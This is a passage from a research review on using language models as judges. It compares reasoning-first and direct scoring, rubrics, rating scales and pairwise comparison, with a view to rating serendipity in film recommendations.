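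Researchers still average scores in this way. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate the safety of chatbot answers from 0 to 100. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 30 and a 40% probability to a score of 40, the answer scores 34.

### Reasoning narrows the range of likely scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied how reasoning affects these probabilities. GPT-4o and three small models scored chatbot answers from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a short explanation. The answers came in pairs with a known winner. The RewardBench benchmark supplied 2,985 pairs, and Zheng and colleagues' data supplied 1,132 on which no human votes contradicted each other. A judge was right about a pair if it gave the better answer the higher score, and a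 tie counted as half right.

Reasoning narrowed the range of likely scores for both models whose spread Wang and colleagues report. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale to 0.3, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.8 to 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. In the formula above, these figures correspond to the uncertainty left at the end of a single run. They do not include variation across runs, so a narrower range does not mean the judge became more reliable.

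The table shows accuracy when the judge's score is the average over its probabilities.

| Judge | RewardBench: reasoning first | RewardBench: direct | Zheng and colleagues' data: reasoning first | Zheng and colleagues' data: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |

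Chain-of-thought reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, but it lowered the small models' accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. Small models may reason badly and then base their judgments on that reasoning. However, much of the loss appears only when researchers can read the model's probabilities for each score and use them to compute an average. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that removing the reasoning raised accuracy across the four judges by a mean of 6.5 points when they used this average, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score.

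Ties explain most of the gap between using the judge's most likely score and using its average score. When Llama scored directly, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of the RewardBench pairs. In those pairs, the average score was still higher for the better answer 69% of the time.

Reasoning was more useful when the judge saw both answers at once and had to name the better one, a setting in which it helped all three small models. The largest difference was for Prometheus on Zheng and colleagues' data, where it scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model must have been picking the worse answer systematically when it scored 33.4%. It may have confused the symbols it had to reply with, in which case the gap exaggerates the value of reasoning.

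Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and one run of reasoning per item. Nearly half of the RewardBench pairs concern mathematics or code, where one answer is correct, and the other dataset leaves out pairs on which people disagreed. Neither dataset is a good test of a quality like serendipity, for which the right score is often in doubt.

### When the prompt already contains criteria

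Reasoning may help a judge work out what a good answer looks like. If so, it should help less when the prompt already explains this. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by removing parts of the prompt. They used BiGGen Bench, a set of chatbot tasks, each with hand-written descriptions of what deserves each score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that deserves a 5. They had GPT-4o score each answer five times and correlated its average score with human ratings.

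| The prompt contains | Direct scoring | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Score descriptions and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Score descriptions only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Chain of thought improved the judge's agreement with people more when the prompt explained less, but it never made up for missing criteria. A judge that reasoned without criteria or rated examples still agreed with people much less than one that scored directly with both.

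Averaging repeated scores helped more reliably than reasoning did. With the full prompt, the average of five scores had a correlation of about 0.665 whether or not the judge reasoned, compared with about 0.635 for a single score from a judge set to always choose the most likely next token. Repeated runs produce different lines of reasoning, or different guesses if there is no reasoning, so their average reflects some of the uncertainty that is missing from a single run. Five direct scores may also cost less than one long explanation. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend direct scoring with averaging when clear score descriptions are available.

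Score descriptions like those in BiGGen Bench are usually not available for serendipity. They are specific to each task and state what a good answer to that particular question should contain. A researcher can define serendipity in general terms, but cannot write down what a particular user would find surprising without already knowing the answer. The row with neither aid is perhaps the closest to a serendipity prompt, which would be a point in favour of reasoning.

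The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps with such bare prompts. Wang and colleagues' prompt listed qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy but did not describe the scores, and reasoning gave GPT-4o no clear advantage. Yamauchi and colleagues found that reasoning gave the same model a gain of 0.065 with neither aid. Yamauchi and colleagues used answers of every quality and asked the model for detailed feedback, while Wang and colleagues only asked which of two answers was better and requested a short explanation. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

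### Giving the score before the explanation

If a judge gives its score before its explanation, the explanation can't affect the score. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used this order in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a study of methods for steering what language models write about. Their judge, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, rated short texts from 0 to 2 on whether they were fluent, stuck to a topic such as carrots, and followed the instruction. The prompt they had borrowed asked for the explanation first, and the judge agreed better with human ratings when they reversed the order.

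With the score first, the weighted kappa between the judge and the human raters was 0.78 for topic, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following instructions. The researchers report no matching figures for the original order, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also served as the human raters. It is easy to see whether a text is about carrots, so an explanation could add little and might mislead the judge.

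The change was also meant to cut costs. The program used only the number, so it could stop the judge before the explanation, which cut each reply from about 150 tokens to 10. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots' answers respect human rights, also has its judges return a label and a score with no reasoning, and uses versions of the models that reason as little as possible, partly to save time and money.

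The order of the score and the explanation matters less for current reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before the visible reply begins. Asking such a model for the score first only moves the visible explanation. To get a score without prior reasoning, the researcher has to switch the reasoning off.

### Nine prompting strategies in 27 languages

Most of this evidence comes from one or two judges and from English text. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested nine prompting strategies on four judges, with texts in 27 languages:

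- Zero-shot prompting gives the judge a description of the criteria and no examples.
- Few-shot prompting adds one excellent and one very poor example, with their scores.
- Prometheus-style prompting asks for a one-sentence reason for the score on each criterion.
- Chain of thought asks the judge to explain each of these scores and list strengths and weaknesses before the overall score.
- Self-consistency runs the chain-of-thought prompt three times and takes the most common score.
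- Role prompting tells the judge that it is, for instance, a professional translator who specialises in English and Swahili.
- Cross-lingual prompting gives English instructions and tells the judge not to penalise text for being in another language.
- Monolingual prompting translates the instructions into the language of the text.
- Trans-Eval has the judge translate the text into English before rating it.

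The judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all openly available and well behind today's best models. They produced 1,068,528 valid scores from 1 to 5 for translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems. Not every strategy suited every task. Most of the texts were human-written references, which Mehrabi and colleagues chose so that differences between scores would come from the judge and the prompt rather than the quality of the text.

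They then calculated what share of the variance in scores each factor explains:

$$\eta^2_f = \frac{SS_f}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average score, and $SS_f$ is the part that factor $f$ accounts for. The factors are the judge, the strategy, and their interaction, which is large if a strategy raises one judge's scores and lowers another's.

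| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Strategy | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Interaction | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

Across all tasks, the choice of judge explains about seven times as much of the variation as the choice of strategy, and the interaction explains nearly five times as much. The shares for translation are low because most of those texts were machine translations into or from African languages, which varied widely in quality. Without these translations, the judge explains 4.8%, the strategy 3.5% and the interaction 11.4%.

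Monolingual prompting is the clearest example of an interaction between prompt and judge. Compared with zero-shot prompting, it raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. The average change across the four judges is only 0.05 points, so a reader who saw only that figure could conclude that the language of the instructions makes no difference.

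Gemma's difference of 0.83 points may come from something that went wrong with its zero-shot prompt rather than from a benefit of translated instructions. Its zero-shot scores were oddly low, averaging 2.29 for question answering even though almost all the answers were correct. Under every other strategy, its scores were in line with the other judges'. This one combination of judge and strategy probably also inflates the interaction in the table. Mehrabi and colleagues mention the low scores but do not report the analysis without them.

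#### Agreement with human ratings

The variance figures do not show which choices make a judge more accurate, because a judge that scores more generously than the others also adds to the variance. Mehrabi and colleagues measured agreement with people on three datasets: 12,565 translations involving African languages, 1,600 English summaries from SummEval and 500 translations from English into German. The table shows rank correlations for four of the strategies. The last column is the average over all three datasets, and the others cover the African-language translations.

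| Strategy | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Average over three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompting | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.483 |
| Cross-lingual | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.422 |
| Monolingual | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| Trans-Eval | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.321 |

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge appears to matter more than the choice of prompt. That holds for the level of the scores, but for these correlations the prompt seems to matter about as much as the judge. Averaged over strategies, the best judge's correlation is 0.11 higher than the worst judge's. Averaged over judges, the gap between the best and worst strategies is 0.13. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the prompt, because the table includes the strategies with the highest and lowest overall averages.

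The effect of prompting on correlation also depended on the model, as monolingual prompting gave Gemma its highest correlation and Aya its lowest. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) likewise found that the choice of model and the choice of prompt can both matter, with leniency shifting by up to 56 percentage points between models and 29 points with a more detailed prompt.

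Role prompting had the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.483. For translation, the role included training in MQM, a standard scheme for marking translation errors that the experts who rated the German translations also used. The role may therefore have worked partly by pointing the judge to the raters' method, but the criteria in all the translation prompts draw on MQM, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Serendipity has no such professional standard, and telling a judge to answer as a particular user, as Kang and colleagues did, is a different kind of role.

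#### Little human data on chain of thought

Mehrabi and colleagues did not use chain of thought for translation, so it is missing from the ranking in which role prompting comes first. Two of their three human-rated datasets consist of translations, so the 1,600 English summaries are their only evidence on whether chain of thought improves agreement with people. The summaries come from SummEval, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval, so the two studies are not independent. Mehrabi and colleagues say that chain of thought "does not consistently achieve the highest human alignment".

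They also say that chain of thought gives the most consistent scores across languages. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the languages' average scores divided by the overall average) is 0.036 for chain of thought and 0.135 for zero-shot prompting. Most of this apparent advantage arises because the zero-shot figure includes translation, the harder task, while the chain-of-thought figure covers only summaries, which varied much less from language to language under most strategies. On summaries alone, the coefficient is 0.021 for chain of thought, 0.025 for few-shot prompting and 0.031 for zero-shot prompting.

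The comparison with zero-shot prompting also tests only the effect of adding written explanations, because the zero-shot prompt already asks for a score on each criterion before the overall score. On summaries, the explanations made the judges stricter about whether a summary covered the article's main ideas, with average scores of about 3.0, compared with 3.5 to 3.8 for zero-shot prompting. Yet chain of thought also produced the highest overall scores for summaries. Gemma's low zero-shot scores partly explain this, but the result still shows that an overall score need not follow from the scores on individual criteria. A model judging serendipity could therefore give a 1 for unexpectedness and still give a 4 overall.

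### Reasoning models and human disagreement

Any model can follow a chain-of-thought prompt, but developers specifically train reasoning models to think at length, usually on problems with one checkable answer. That training could be a handicap on tasks where people legitimately give different answers.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps models predict how human raters split on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Several people had labelled each item, and the model had to predict the share who said yes. If three of five raters called a post hateful, the correct prediction was 60%. They compared reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, in sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

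The reasoning models made the better prediction in 62% of the comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items where at least a third of the raters took the minority view. People agree about most items, so a model that leans strongly to one side often does well on a random sample and fails where opinions divide. Making the reasoning models think for longer did not clearly improve their predictions on the items that divided raters.

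A chain-of-thought prompt had the opposite effect on the ordinary chat models, improving their predictions in 70% of the comparisons on divided items and 72% on the random sample. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning narrows the range of likely scores. Wang and colleagues' judges had to explain and then give a single score, so their reasoning supported one answer. Ni and colleagues told their models to consider why people might disagree, so the models could list reasons for both answers before giving a percentage.

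Asking the model for the percentage also worked far better than inferring it from repeated answers. When Ni and colleagues asked for a yes or no ten times and counted the answers, the result was worse in 98% of the comparisons on items where people disagreed. Variation in a model's answers is evidently a poor guide to whether people disagree. Wang and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o's probabilities. On 1,000 chatbot answers that several people had rated, the spread of its scores correlated with the spread of human ratings at 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but hardly at all for complexity or length.

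These results do not show that reasoning itself causes the problem. The paired models in Ni and colleagues' study share a base model but differ in all their later training. R1 also dates from early 2025. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would be a better test. Reasoning models can also be better judges of a subjective quality when the target is a single score, as they were in Schopf and Färber's benchmark on the novelty of research ideas.

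How much this matters for serendipity depends on what the researcher wants to know. A single answer is enough when the question is how one user felt, but estimating what share of users would welcome a film requires the kind of prediction that the reasoning models got wrong. For that estimate, asking the model for the percentage directly would probably work better.

### What rated examples teach a judge

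A rated example shows the judge what the criterion means in practice, how strict the raters are, and which scores they use most. Knowing the raters' strictness and usual scores can bring a judge's scores closer to people's without improving its judgment, as seems to have happened with one of Kang and colleagues' models on films. In most of their other tests, examples also raised the correlation with people's scores, so those judges learned something about which items deserve higher scores.

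The same information can mislead a judge. The judge may learn the wrong mix of scores, as Tokutake and colleagues' judges may have done, or pick up on an accidental feature. If the only example with a score of 5 is a foreign film, the judge might treat foreign films as serendipitous. Examples from other users convey an average standard, which helps little if the user in question is unusually hard to surprise.

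Ni and colleagues' results show how much the effect of examples depends on the dataset. They gave the models five examples: two where people agreed on yes, two where they agreed on no, and one where they disagreed. On a random sample of items, the examples improved predictions in 80% of the comparisons for hate speech, 13% for ambiguous emotions, and none for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Perhaps including four cases of agreement made disagreement about helpfulness look rarer than it is, but Ni and colleagues used the same mix throughout, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

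In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, adding an excellent and a very poor example to the prompt hardly changed how consistent the scores were across languages. The coefficient of variation was 0.133, compared with 0.135 for zero-shot prompting. Examples at the two ends of the scale may not help much with the items in between, where most disagreements between judges and people occur.

Shuffling the scores among the examples would separate what the judge learns about the scale from what it learns about serendipity. The judge would still see how often each score occurs, but not which items earned it. If its error falls just as much with shuffled scores as with real ones, the examples only taught it which scores are typical. If its correlation with users' answers rises only with the real scores, the examples taught it something about serendipity. With the film survey, this control would take one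 extra run per prompt. The researcher should repeat it with several sets of examples, since any one set may happen to be helpful or misleading.

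## Experiments on rating scales, rubrics and pairwise comparison

The prompt for an LLM judge sets the rating scale, how closely a rubric (a written description of what earns each score) defines the points on that scale, and whether the judge sees one item or two. All of these choices can change the scores, but there is less evidence that they help the judge tell good items from bad.

### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

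Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the rating scale and the amount of detail in the prompt for ten reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated short sentences that another model, xAI's Grok 4.1, had written to vary in sentiment or toxicity. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7, with 10 raters for each of the 501 sentiment sentences and 15 for each of the 521 toxicity sentences.

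The base prompt gave only the task and the scale. A short prompt added instructions and three rated examples, and a long one added descriptions of the scores, reasoning steps and more examples. These three prompts and four scales were used to make 120 judges for each quality. The table shows how far their scores were from the average human rating, with all scores converted to the 1–7 scale. Bias is the absolute difference between a judge's average score and the average human score, and error is the mean absolute error (MAE) per sentence.

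| Scale | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: error | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The overall average bias was 0.11 points, which is the main reason Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most judges reliable. But scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out in this figure, and the average error per sentence was 0.49 points. For example, TextBlob, a simple program that rates sentiment by looking up words, had a bias of only 0.02 points but an average error of 1.46 points per sentence.

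The LLM judges did much better than that, with a Krippendorff's alpha against the human averages of about 0.96 for sentiment and between 0.91 and 0.94 for toxicity, depending on the prompt. The task was fairly easy, though. Grok had written the sentences on request, and they ranged from remarks about the night sky to open insults. Judges could also rate each sentence from its text alone, which is not possible for serendipity.

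No model was consistently the best. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. The rankings changed this much partly because the models performed similarly, with average errors on sentiment ranging only from 0.34 to 0.41. Averaging the scores of three models reduced the bias by more than a third.

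Errors were somewhat smaller on the two finer scales than on the 1–7 scale, but this doesn't necessarily mean the judges noticed more. The average of ten people's ratings is often a fraction, such as 3.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers cannot match. If the averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding alone gives even a perfect judge an average error of 0.25 points.

#### A scale centred on zero

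Changing only the rating scale shifted one judge's average toxicity score by 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale produced the largest shifts. Without it, the largest shift was 0.29 points.

On that scale, −3 means "not at all toxic", but Vaugrante and Hagendorff think that judges treated 0 as neutral. A 0 converts to a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7, so a judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 has in effect rated it moderately toxic. Doing this for a tenth of all sentences would be enough to raise a judge's average by 0.3 points, and the average rise was 0.31.

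The other results fit this explanation. The centred scale was not especially harmful for sentiment, where 0 means neutral, and it was less harmful for toxicity when a long prompt explained the scores. Serendipity, like toxicity, runs from none to a lot, so a scale that starts at 0 or 1 is the safer choice.

### Whether a scale from 0 to 5 is best

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, covering tasks such as rating summaries and detecting toxic text. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, rated all 150 items on three scales. The researchers then compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

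$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is the variance from differences between items, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from one side scoring higher overall, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when a judge scores every item one point too high.

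In Li and colleagues' study, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly better results for finer scales, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could answer 3.5 out of 5 without rounding. Their human raters also used the same scale as the models each time, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every judge with the same human ratings from 1 to 7. The only scale in both studies, 0–100, did well in both.

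The lead of the 0–5 scale over 0–100 is also too small to rely on with 150 items, and the best scale differed between benchmarks. The poor result for 0–10 may have more to do with the students than with the models. The six models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, but neither group of students did. The women's agreement with each other stayed at 0.93, and the men's fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on 0–10.

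How much a model's scores changed with the scale depended on what it was rating. For toxicity, its scores on the three scales agreed almost perfectly, with an average ICC of 0.95. For the quality of chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and for Mistral 7B, the smallest model, it was 0.48. The choice of scale therefore matters more for loosely defined qualities, which presumably include serendipity, and scores from studies that used different scales may not be comparable.

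### Detailed prompts and stricter verdicts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked their ten models to judge answers as correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, in response to 600 very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They tested each judge with all three levels of prompt detail at both low and medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

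The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. The level of detail hardly affected this figure, but it changed which mistakes they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong approvals. The counts below are calculated from their figures, with 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
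| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt prevented about 80 wrong approvals but caused 150 wrong rejections, so it made the judges stricter without making them more accurate. Some of the wrong rejections may be responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, because the prompt instructs the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer and to reject the whole response for one critical error.

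The judge performed almost the same at low and medium reasoning effort. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at medium effort, and leniency was 67% and 69%. But the prompt included the verified answer, so the judge only had to decide whether two answers matched, which often takes little reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not vary reasoning effort for the sentiment and toxicity ratings, so their result is weak evidence about how effort affects ratings of qualities that have no answer key.

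The accuracy figures are probably also too high, because most of the reference labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 judges gave the same verdict on an answer, that verdict became the reference label. This decided the labels for 553 of the 600 answers. All 60 judges agreed on 429 of those, so no judge could be marked wrong on them, even if they all made the same mistake.

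The researchers labelled the other 47 answers by hand, and the judges were right about these only 64% of the time. This understates their general accuracy, since these were the answers that divided the judges most. Accuracy varied widely between models, from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81% for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b. Nearly all of Gemini's errors were approvals of answers it should have rejected, possibly because it favoured answers from another Gemini model.

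### What rubrics change

Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing what each score means brought GPT-4o's ratings much closer to people's. A rubric can still require finer distinctions than a judge can make reliably. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B graded school pupils' short answers to science questions, using a reference answer and the dataset's grading guidelines. Its agreement with the human labels fell from 76% (kappa 0.51) with two grades, correct and incorrect, to 57% (kappa 0.34) with five.

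Accuracy inevitably drops somewhat when there are more grades to choose from, but kappa, which corrects for at least part of this, also fell. The model was more lenient than the human graders and often called irrelevant answers "partially correct". Deng and colleagues always included the rubric, so their experiment shows the effect of adding grades, not of having a rubric. The five grades are kinds of answer, such as "contradictory" or "irrelevant", rather than points on a scale like the serendipity scores from 1 to 5.

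They also asked the model for each grade ten times and left a person to grade the answers on which its replies were too divided. Under the strictest rule, the model graded only 54% of the answers on the five-grade task, and its accuracy on those was still only 64%, so a model can evidently grade an answer consistently and still be wrong.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, also reports better agreement with fewer grades. Agreement with people, measured by macro F1, rose by about 20 percentage points when judges marked each criterion as met or not met, with no option for partial credit. However, random guessing among equally common grades scores a macro F1 of 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two, so much of the gain could come from the easier task.

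#### Clearer wording and agreement between judges

If several judges disagree about a rubric, a natural response is to clarify the clauses they disagree on. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five recent judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits the rubric into separate criteria.
2. All five judges apply each criterion to a sample of items.
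3. The model rewrites the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, and adds examples where it can.
4. The judges score new items with the edited rubric.

As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria in the same way. They used human ratings only to check the results.

On news summaries, the edits raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges by 0.069, from 0.577 to about 0.65, while rewriting the other criteria had little effect. So the procedure found the clauses causing disagreement, but the judges' agreement with human experts did not measurably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance.

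This could happen with serendipity. Suppose judges disagree about the word "unexpected", and a researcher redefines it as "from a genre that is not in the user's history". The judges will agree more often, but a user who has never watched a western may have heard about a famous one for years and would not be surprised to see it recommended.

### Scoring one item or comparing two

Researchers often assume that models, like people, compare two items more reliably than they score one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable than scores and closer to human judgment. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an early example, in which ChatGPT estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its estimates correlated with the reference at 0.40 when it compared questions in pairs and at 0.18 when it rated them one at a time.

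Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows one reason why comparing can work better. He had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 requests from 0 to 100, and checked how much one would gain by always choosing the answer with the highest score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

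GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21%. Much of the correlation came from differences between requests, since some requests got good answers from every chatbot and others from none. Knowing this does not help to choose among four answers to the same request. Within a request, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

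Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the scores were tied but the reference favored one answer, GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time in direct comparison. It could therefore detect many differences that did not show up in its scores. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the recovery figures. Pairwise judging also did not always help GPT-5 pick the best of four answers.

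*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the stronger of two judges was better at ranking but worse at scoring, because so many of its scores were 0 or 9.

#### When comparing does worse

The tendency to pick a winner in pairwise comparison is a weakness when the items are equally good. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four Llama and Qwen models pairs of answers that both followed every formatting instruction, and asked the models to judge only how well the answers did so. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them.

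Irrelevant features can decide a pairwise comparison. Tripathi and colleagues took the losing answer from each pair and had a model make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. About 35% of the pairwise verdicts flipped in favour of the rewritten answer, compared with 9% of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately.

The low figure for separate scores could partly reflect coarse scoring, since a judge that seldom changes its scores is hard to mislead but may also miss real improvements. A further test suggests that coarse scoring is not the only reason. It used one answer that followed all three formatting instructions and another that broke at least one but sounded more assertive. Adding the assertive tone made pairwise judges pick the correct answer much less often, while judges that scored each answer separately did about as well as before.

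Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had twelve openly available models judge pairs of replies to hateful posts, both by scoring each reply separately and by comparing the two directly. They then converted the scores into pairwise verdicts, counting equal scores as a tie. For some models, these verdicts agreed with experts better than the direct comparisons did. When Qwen2.5-72B judged whether replies made coherent arguments, its kappa with experts was 0.35 using converted scores and 0.25 using direct comparisons.

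The experts also scored each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues derived the correct verdict for each pair from those scores. Half of the pairs were ties, which favours a judge that often gives equal scores.

Differences in how often reference scores tie may explain much of the conflict between these studies. Pairwise comparison worked much better than scoring on Landesberg's main dataset, where only 16% of pairs had equal reference scores. Scoring worked better in Tripathi and colleagues' test with equally good answers, where every pair should have been a tie. In the MovieLens film survey, about a third of random pairs of films would tie on Tokutake and colleagues' labels. It is hard to know how many of those ties are real, because two films can share a score of 2 even if the user found one slightly more surprising.

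### What a comparison reveals about serendipity

Pairwise comparison has some advantages for judging serendipity. A judge that would give nearly every film a 2 has to choose which of two films is the better surprise. If the judge overrates films, it probably overrates both, so much of the error cancels out. And since both films are for the same user, guessing which users are easy to please doesn't help the judge choose.

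The price is that comparisons give an order but no absolute level. The Elo system, which comes from chess, shows why. It turns wins and losses into ratings, on the assumption that the expected result for item A against item B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Only the difference between the ratings matters. A film rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,500 in 64% of comparisons, and so should a film rated 600 against one rated 500. No number of comparisons can show which pair of ratings is right. If a recommender suggests ten more heist films to a user who has just watched nine, one of them will come out on top, though none is a surprise.

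Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, show how easily the ranking of papers can be confused with their absolute quality. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, either by scoring each from 1 to 10 or by comparing pairs. They converted the comparisons to Elo ratings and rescaled these so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10. Of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, the threshold for acceptance, direct scoring also placed only 4% below 6, while the rescaled Elo ratings placed 66% below it.

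The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the reviewers' scores. The Elo ratings had done better because of where they lay on the scale, which was partly a result of the stretching, while GPT-4o-mini had given almost every paper a direct score between 6 and 8. Huang and Zhou then judged all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers had. With these cut-offs, direct scoring agreed with the reviewers slightly better (a kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.08) and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model.

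For serendipity, the right method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Comparisons may be enough to find out which of two recommenders surprises users more, if the judge compares their suggestions for the same users. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that mistakes on close pairs only slightly reduce the accuracy of the overall ranking, so they matter little here. But one recommender could win 60% of the comparisons whether both offer many welcome surprises or both offer few. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show what share of recommendations are serendipitous, which is what Tokutake and colleagues wanted to know. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) likewise notes that marking students' work calls for absolute scores.

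Comparing two films at once may also lead a judge to give too much weight to a striking feature. For example, one film may be a slightly unusual thriller that the user would love, and the other a silent film from 1920 that she would switch off after ten minutes. A judge could pick the silent film because it is obviously the less expected of the two, much as Tripathi and colleagues' judges picked the more assertive answer. Asking separately which film is less expected and which is more useful would show whether this happens.

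The film survey could test all of this, because most of its users answered questions about several films, which gives roughly 4,000 pairs of films rated by the same user. A researcher could have one model both score the films individually and compare them in pairs, then check which method more often picks the film that the user found more serendipitous. Neither Tokutake and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tried pairwise questions. The Taobao survey cannot be used this way because each shopper rated only one product.

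## Tests for bias and inconsistency that need no correct answers

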